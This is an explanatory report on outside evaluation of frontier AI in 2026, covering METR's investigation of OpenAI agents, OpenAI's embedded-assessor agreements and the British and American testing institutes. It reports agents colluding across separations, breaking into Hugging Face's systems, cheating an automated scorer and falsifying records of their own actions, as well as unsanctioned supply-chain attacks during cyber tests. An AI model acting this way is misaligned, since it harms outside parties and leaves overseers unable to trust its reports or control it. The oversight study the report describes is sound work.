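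The day before, Anthropic had published a system card (a document on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company said it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

It makes sense to act on a forecast here, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after researchers have done the work that produced it. By then, the faster research may have been under way for months, and a company that waited for proof could respond too late. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check. The filing doesn't name these future models or say how much they should speed up research, or when. METR saw the forecasts of future models' results but could not publish them. The public therefore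 can't judge whether Anthropic has good reason to expect to progress twice as fast.

The declaration does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model. Under its policy, Anthropic plans at this stage to record critical AI development work and use AI to watch for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic assessments of alignment, and internal attacks on its safeguards that should find more weaknesses than the outside hackers it rewards. Its risk reports are to describe progress on these plans and undergo external review. The policy has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. When it declared the threshold met, it was still "evaluating the implications".

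## OpenAI's incident investigation and its four outside assessors

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI did not know at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to work out how the models had behaved.

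### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research conducted the investigation. They published their 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then let them return twice in August because they had questions about the data and had found it incomplete. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate.

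The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely followed a list METR had published the day before: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the bad behaviour.

The agreement also barred the investigators from asking whether the incident was part of a pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's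 systems after 13 July. The report therefore describes in detail what the agents did that week but does little to explain why OpenAI failed to stop them.

Within those limits, the investigators had generous access, which improved with each visit. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection favored agents that took part in the attack, so the sample couldn't show how many others stayed out of it. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with the models' written reasoning. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

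The assessors could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run new experiments on the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

METR concluded that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public was already using. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, largely because they thought it would help the other agents.

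OpenAI had asked whether the test contributed to the incident, and it had. The test's makers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat the automated scorer. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they reasoned about fooling the scorer and never about fooling people. That is mildly reassuring about their motives, but a false record also misleads human investigators.

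Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could not read everything themselves and gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One copy described an agent's malicious action without making clear that the action was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but said it might have done so without METR noticing. Using a model from another company would have avoided this problem, but OpenAI would have had to send its transcripts to a competitor.

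OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR says nothing else important to its conclusions is missing.

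In a footnote that deserves more attention than the redactions, METR says it was aware that its work might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its findings. The admission is to its credit, but the same pressure will exist whenever a company can refuse future investigations.

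Fortune reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day. METR had not seen that account beforehand and had not agreed to check it, so the outside report doesn't verify it.

### Three dismissals in October

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact there during the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed him along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

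OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It described a pattern of misconduct but has not said publicly what the violations were. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a later statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not work without a high degree of trust.

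Each of the three researchers tells a different story:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and never in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.
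- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

On 8 October they published a joint letter denying any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

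Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public evidence. OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't disclose without exposing the same information again or compromising the former employees' privacy, but it has given outsiders nothing to check. The researchers don't give a single clear account of METR's role either, since only Korbak says OpenAI gave his contact with METR as the reason.

The effect on evaluators doesn't depend much on who is right. Embedded evaluation relies on staff who will speak frankly to outsiders. An employee who has heard that Korbak lost his job over METR, and who can't find out what he did wrong, has good reason to say as little as possible. The letter says that current staff are already afraid to speak up, and that the dismissals might serve to justify ending OpenAI's work with METR or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI did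 not end its work with METR, which was one of the four organisations it named the following month.

### The four agreements of 16 November

In September, OpenAI said what it wanted from outside evaluators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the document, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts. It asks evaluators to examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately, with assumptions and remaining uncertainties stated. Evaluators would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff kept to its conditions, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wants them to attack its safeguards. The agreements it announced on 16 November cover parts of this programme.

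**Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to examine its four earlier claims about subversion, which cover training incentives, deliberate provocation, internal use and detection. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised access that includes selected unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, records of training changes, and behaviour the monitors have flagged, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo Research will write one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims.

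Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI before. Their joint research tested methods for training models not to scheme, and found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour satisfying a grader over doing what the user asked. This gives the team relevant experience for assessing the claim about training incentives. However, Apollo is also assessing a company with which it has published research, a milder form of the familiarity that regulators try to prevent by rotating bank examiners.

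**Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, has the shortest stay. Its staff get six weeks from early December, mostly to examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing what the trainers wanted). This is a sensible use of a short visit, since OpenAI relies on those tests for every model and any blind spot will recur. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what the team may see: a handful of models (including at least one that only OpenAI staff use), selected alignment tests, many transcripts and the safety case documents. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

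**METR** plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, read what the model did in training and evaluation, and compare this with the monitoring records. In August, METR could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and of the four agreements this one comes closest to allowing that. The second assessment would test OpenAI's monitors, following a recent exercise in which METR tried to get past them. OpenAI says that it and METR have only "preliminarily agreed" to this second assessment.

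**Goodfire** has a different role from the other three assessors. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, and its researchers will use Goodfire's own software to monitor and debug OpenAI's training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a specialist that helps to improve a training run is poorly placed to judge that run for the public. It would be more accurate for OpenAI to call Goodfire a research partner.

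### Rules the evaluators work under

OpenAI published a protocol for these assessments covering scope, premises, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. The agreements with Transluce and Apollo Research show how much of it works in practice.

Transluce may ask at any point to expand the scope of its access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant the request. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

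The work takes place on site, where Transluce uses OpenAI's devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team beforehand and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company that hands over unreleased models has good reason to vet the people who will use them. But OpenAI could also use this power to reject a critic and cite one of those grounds. Publishing the number of rejected candidates would be an easy check on this.

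The protocol also provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These matter more than usual because METR also has staff at Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI.

The rules on disputes are the best part of Transluce's agreement. Transluce first takes a disagreement over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. If they can't settle it, it can go to senior executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a group under the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees the company independently. If that route fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee also receives the unredacted findings, so people with authority over the company will know what OpenAI kept out of the public report, though they don't have to act on it.

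Before publication, OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can tell readers how redactions affected their work. OpenAI's September principles also give developers time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such delays are normal for security flaws, since an early report could help attackers, but a company could also use the delay to hold back a bad finding until it is out of date.

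Transluce accepted one more serious restriction. It may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If Transluce found the same tendencies in that model's successor, it would tell the committee but could not tell the public.

### What happens when an employee mentions something

Evaluators working in an office hear information that isn't written in any document. Apollo Research may publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation, or if Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

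There is a reasonable case for the rule. Employees sometimes get things wrong or repeat rumours, so an evaluator who published an employee's remark as a finding could mislead readers and get the employee into trouble. OpenAI would probably then keep its staff away from evaluators altogether.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that somebody turned off a monitor on some internal agents for ten days in January. This matters for the claim that models never attempted subversion during internal use, because nobody would have been watching for it then. Apollo Research asks OpenAI to confirm the story.

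| What happens | What Apollo Research can publish | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI confirms it | The ten-day gap, on OpenAI's word | The monitor was off, and for how long |
| OpenAI declines, but the monitoring records show the gap | The gap, as its own finding | The same, from better evidence |
| OpenAI declines, and Apollo Research cannot establish it | That OpenAI declined, and how this limits the conclusions | Staff said something relevant, and OpenAI did not confirm it |

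In the last case, the reader doesn't know what the engineer said or whether it was true. OpenAI might have refused because the engineer was mistaken, because the gap was embarrassing, or because confirming it would reveal how the monitors work. A careful reader could correctly conclude only that the claim lacks support for some unknown period. But a refused attestation will get less attention than ten days without a monitor would, so declining does OpenAI little harm.

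If OpenAI refuses an attestation, Apollo Research would need the monitoring records for those ten days to establish the gap independently. It would still depend on OpenAI for these, because it can see only the records the two sides agreed on. Apollo could make refusals more informative by reporting how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined. One refusal out of thirty would suggest that OpenAI occasionally has something to keep secret, while twenty would suggest that it doesn't want its staff's remarks published.

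### "An awkward overpromise"

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise in September of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She wants evaluators to interview staff because staff can tell them what they have missed.

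Under Apollo Research's terms, for example, OpenAI approves in advance certain employees who may speak with the team. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. This helps when evaluators already know whom they want to interview, but it does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing. After October, such an employee has more reason to keep quiet. The new rules resemble what the three dismissed researchers had feared, although there is no public evidence that the dismissals led to the rules.

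Korbak objects to the whole design. He argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and he calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to drop quietly. His distinction is a good one, because a team hired to check alignment tests will keep to that job even if the real trouble that month is in the permissions OpenAI gives its agents. But it applies less to METR's agreement, which lets METR set its own priorities, though only within a training run.

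Ahmad answered on X that OpenAI was giving the evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This is true of the models, since an ordinary outside tester never sees a checkpoint from the middle of training. Ahmad's reply doesn't address the complaint about people and conversations.

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. There is no industry-wide standard, but OpenAI had a starting point in the five minimum conditions the AI Evaluator Forum had published two months earlier. Transluce will use the Forum's AEF-1 standard to document the conditions of this pilot.

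The evaluators have not claimed that the terms fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and that embedded assessments can't replace other kinds of public transparency and oversight. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in late September that outside testing needs access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later Apollo accepted much less access, and it calls its right to explain the resulting limits an essential part of the deal.

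People could disagree about whether the evaluators should have held out for more. If all four had refused, OpenAI might have offered more, or it might have found less careful partners. By accepting, they lend their names to a programme they know falls short. Accepting seems defensible for a pilot because Transluce and Apollo Research can tell the public what they were not allowed to see. A second round on the same terms would be harder to defend. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI will treat the pilot as a step towards what Altman promised. Transluce's six weeks end around mid-January. It and OpenAI plan to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access, but they have not yet settled the details.

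## Government institutes as standing evaluators

The outside evaluators at OpenAI work under agreements that last weeks or months, and they have to negotiate each new one. A government institute keeps its staff and budget between assessments, so it can test one model after another for years. Britain and the United States each have such an institute, but neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model, so both depend on invitations almost as much as METR does.

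### The British institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce it had set up with £100 million earlier that year. In February 2025 it changed the name to the AI Security Institute to signal more attention to crime and national security. The institute describes itself as a directorate of the science ministry, not a regulator. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute has recruited top technical people even though private companies pay more.

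AISI's access to models before release depends on voluntary agreements. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and added one with Microsoft in May 2026. AISI uses API access to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with dangerous chemistry and biology, how much the model can do by itself, and how easily an attacker can get past its safeguards.

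AISI also tests models that are already public. In July 2026, it and the American institute assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. That month AISI also published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier developers use internally. This work resembles METR's three weeks at Anthropic and shows that a government body can do more than API testing when companies agree.

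AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that for its first two years it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It now publishes more, including findings about named models. In September 2026 it reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on. Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such comparisons are useful to outsiders because they name the company and show a change for the worse.

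AISI has also disclosed a serious failure of its own. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI tightened the security of its tests, and in October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. OpenAI and Anthropic had also let models reach outside systems during cyber tests that summer or earlier. Any evaluator that tests dangerous abilities, including a government institute, therefore needs containment at least as good as the developer's.

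### The American institute and the classified tests

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, federal policy had also moved from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

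CAISI, like AISI, relies on agreements with developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to the companies' major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that Google, xAI and Microsoft have also submitted models for security testing. CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

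In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the intelligence agencies a larger role in testing. The text in the Federal Register requires officials to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to "trusted partners", companies with early access. GovCIO Media reports that officials can't use the order to create licensing or preclearance requirements, so a developer may decline. Bills before Congress would make some testing compulsory, but none has become law.

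Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models on them. But the administration has withheld much more than the tasks. When it finalised the tests in early August, an official did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had still not released the framework. By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit, which Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, links to complaints about how little they had disclosed.

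The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models first. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. This would add a competent second opinion, but it would cause some delay and the public would still not see the results.

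NIST has also started a separate project, the AI Technology Evaluation. Announced in July, it will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If NIST can keep that data away from developers, the scores should stay meaningful for longer than those on public benchmarks.

### Two years of tests on one timeline

An institute that tests models for years can measure how they change. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems and covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI plots different sets of tasks separately, rather than merging them into one index as Epoch AI does, so a reader can see that models improved quickly at one skill and slowly at another.

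AISI usually runs each task ten times. If a model succeeds three times, its success rate on that task is 0.3, and its overall score is the average of these rates. AISI then calculates how uncertain that average is:

standard error = s / √n

In this formula, n is the number of tasks, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much success rates vary from task to task. If a set has 100 tasks and s is 0.4, the standard error is 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so a two-point gap between models is weak evidence that one is better. Running every task 100 times instead of ten would barely help, because extra attempts don't increase n.

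AISI plots each score at the date of the model's first release and draws a line showing the best score so far. Because this line never falls, a lucky result stays on it until another model scores higher, and testing more models makes such a result more likely. For some models from before 2025, AISI tested a later checkpoint but used the original release date. If the later checkpoint was better, the chart shows the improvement too early and makes subsequent progress look slower.

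AISI used METR's time-horizon method for cyber tasks. In early 2023, models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert over an hour. AISI estimated that this task length doubled every eight months or faster. Models rarely completed apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, but later completed half of them on average. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years of human experience.

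In biology and chemistry, AISI compares models with experts who hold doctorates. The experts scored 44% at helping to fix failed laboratory experiments, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, at about 83%. An institute that reports results relative to experts should always give the experts' score as well, as AISI does, because readers could otherwise mistake "90% better" for a nearly perfect score.

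AISI's findings on safeguards are harder to interpret. It found a universal jailbreak, a way to get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it tested. This took an expert ten minutes for one system, using a known weakness, but more than seven hours and a new method for another system released six months later. Two systems are too few to show that safeguards in general are improving quickly, and AISI found that some other recent systems still fell to basic attacks. It also found that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into them.

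AISI accepts that it may have underestimated what models can do. It often couldn't fine-tune them (train them further for a task), and it didn't always build special software to help them or let them use as much computing power as they could have used. In one experiment, two weeks spent improving the software around a model raised its score on cyber tasks by nearly ten points. In a 2026 study, AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes both individual scores and how fast the most capable models appear to improve. Readers can't easily check whether AISI gave old and new models similar help.

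AISI also leaves out the names of models and companies. Readers can follow the industry as a whole but can't tell which developer has weak safeguards, so they can't put pressure on it. The anonymity probably makes it easier for companies to keep cooperating.

AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions. Its blog listed no second edition by late October 2026, but AISI had updated parts of the first in shorter studies. In May it reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It later found that two leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Chinese and American companies competing on this measure could not have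 made this comparison as credibly.

### A permanent body that needs permission

A government evaluator has advantages that a non-profit can't easily copy. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's official cyber defence body, and can draw on secret knowledge about real attackers. It doesn't sell evaluations, so no developer can take its business elsewhere after a bad result. It also has a route to people in power. In November 2026 it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), an open letter from its two directors. A non-profit such as METR can also publish a letter, but it would be writing from outside the government.

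Political control, however, can damage an institute quickly. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared them with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a shorter explanation, "Because they're American companies". AISI's access was already uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

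The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without early access. That is longer than some evaluators get for an entire pre-release test, so AISI could have missed the chance to test a model before its release. The White House only had to ask companies that want to stay on good terms with it, and didn't need a law. AISI could still test any publicly available model, which is a good reason for an institute not to build all its work around early access.

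On 12 October the British government announced new measures against AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Muncaster reports that they include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). Five weeks later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described AISI as relying on companies' goodwill and said that changing this would take legislation.

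One proposal is for AISI to do less pre-release testing and more to support private evaluators in Britain. It could maintain Inspect, its free testing software, as an industry standard, which is realistic because other institutes and evaluators already use it. It could also help set the requirements that a national accreditation body would use to certify firms. The wider plan carries a risk that the proposal doesn't discuss. The British government hopes that AI assurance will become an industry worth nearly £20 billion a year, and an institute responsible for promoting that industry would find it harder to report that the industry's evaluations are poor.

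A power to demand models would not solve every problem either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including AISI's testing. A court could remove most of the secrecy around a simple sentencing tool by ordering the company to disclose how it works. Rost argues that disclosure does much less for a frontier model that recognises tests and adapts its behaviour, even if the evaluator has the weights and training records. The comparison is one researcher's judgement, but AISI has had relevant experience. In April 2026 it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

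### Ten institutes and three joint tests

AISI and CAISI belong to an international network with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU AI Office. In late 2025, its members renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines what each member did in the network's three published joint tests.

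| Joint test | Who led | What they tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks | The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cyber) | Two open-weight models in ten languages, with over 6,000 translated prompts, plus cyber tasks | Automated scorers disagreed with people more than 5% of the time in six languages |
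| July 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), UK (cyber) | AI agents carrying out tasks | Automated scorers disagreed with people 15–41% of the time |

The results are more useful for judging evaluation methods than for judging any particular model. The most useful finding is about AI scoring, which evaluators now depend on because people can't read all the results. The worst AI scorer's ratings differed from those of human reviewers on about two results in five. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that used the same scorer in every language could easily mistake a scoring error for evidence that a model is safe or dangerous.

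The joint tests have not tracked change over time, since each one covered a different subject. The United States did not take part in the third, and Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after it as of October 2026. Members still meet to work on best practice, most recently in Seoul in July. Smaller groups have been more productive. The British and American institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before their release in late 2024, and later resumed joint testing with an evaluation of Kimi K3.

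Six countries and ten companies made a broader but weaker promise on 9 November 2026, when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's report on the signing, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, says the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use almost the same wording in their own policies.

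### Standing capacity in Africa

Kenya is the network's only African member, and its experience shows how an institute can take part in an evaluation without being able to carry one out. Adan and colleagues study this difference using a framework called PAAI, after its four parts:

- **Power** covers who designs the tests and who controls the resources. Design includes choosing the harms, tasks and scoring. Resources include computing power, data, money and access to models.
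- **Access** concerns the terms on which an evaluator gets those resources, such as how long they last and whether the provider can withdraw them.
- **Adequacy** is whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the system.
- **Independence** is whether the evaluator can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue, without needing anyone's approval.

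The two kinds of power produce four arrangements:

| | Evaluator controls the resources, at least partly | Others control the resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator designs the tests** | Constrained independence, e.g. Sunbird AI and Lelapa AI | Dependent innovation, e.g. AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages |
| **Others mostly design the tests** | Execution without design, e.g. the EU AI Office in July 2025 | Extractive collaboration, e.g. Kenya's institute |

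In the February 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute scored and analysed answers in Kiswahili. By July it had a larger role, writing ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any model or has a right to repeat the tests. If a developer had released a new model the following month, Kenya's institute would have had no documented way to run its own tasks on it.

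Poverty alone doesn't explain why Kenya has no recorded model runs in the joint tests, because Canada has none either. The published reports also can't show whether either country wanted a different role. The arrangement still had a practical drawback, because Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automated scorers were least reliable, and Kenya's institute, which was best placed to notice, had little influence over them.

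Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, had much more control over its study of how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, two African languages. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for about 20 hours on high-end processors. Sunbird designed and ran the study, and published the results and models, without needing approval from a technology company. Adan and colleagues rate the project's independence as high, a rating they give to only two of the twelve projects in their sample.

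Lelapa AI, a South African company, built InkubaLM, a small language model for African languages, and tested it on six tasks. Lelapa controlled the design and kept ownership of the model, but it used free credits from Microsoft to get the eight processors it needed. Adan and colleagues rate Lelapa's independence as partial because Microsoft could have withdrawn the credits.

Both organisations were testing models they had trained themselves. Their tests are good evidence that African teams can do rigorous technical work, but they don't show what happens when an African evaluator criticises the company that supplies its computing power. Masakhane, an African research community, came closer to that situation when it used its Uhura benchmark to test OpenAI and Anthropic models. But it relied on free credits from OpenAI, and several of the Uhura paper's authors worked at OpenAI.

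None of the twelve projects documented all three of dedicated computing power, a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, but public documents don't show that it has its own computing power. These findings are based on public documents up to December 2025, so unpublished arrangements could exist. The sample is also small and leaves out projects that published too little detail.

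Project grants don't fill the gap because they pay for a final result, which repeated evaluation never reaches. Suppose a team gets a one-year grant to build a test of whether chatbots help fraudsters who write in Kiswahili. It recruits native speakers, writes the questions, tests that year's models and publishes a paper. The next year the developers replace their models, and some of the questions have leaked. The team needs money to write new questions, query the new models and check the answers by hand, but its grant has ended and its staff may have found other work. A new application has to compete with more original projects, even though repeating the test would show whether the danger is growing.

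Credits from technology companies have the same problem. Adan and colleagues found that none of the access programmes the projects used offered long-term access with automatic renewal. The team behind IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, had to combine five short-term sources of support. Even Sunbird's rating depends on Adan and colleagues' generous rule that a grant counts as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts. Sunbird was independent during its study but had no guarantee that it could repeat the work.

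They recommend multi-year funding, dedicated computing power, and direct access to models for every institute in a joint test. For simple tests, computing power may be the easiest of these to provide. One study in their sample, led from Barcelona, needed only one consumer graphics card to test a medical AI model on scans from five African countries, though the African hospitals had no recorded part in the analysis. Tests of frontier agents use far more computing power, as AISI's work on spending limits suggests, and institutes must pay salaries whether or not a new model comes out. Kenya's institute already has a team and a mandate, so giving it computing power and direct access to models would probably be cheaper than founding a new institute.

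## Mandatory audits and licensed verifiers in the United States

Developers chose to let METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes examine their unreleased models, and they could refuse next time. Some American states have begun to replace that choice with legal duties. Illinois has required companies to undergo an audit, and California has set rules for who may perform one. If a state requires audits but lets companies hire anyone, they can look for a lenient auditor. Approving auditors, in turn, achieves little if no company has to hire one.

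### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to the Daily Herald, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but were unwilling to. The act resembles earlier laws in California and New York, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither state requires an independent audit.

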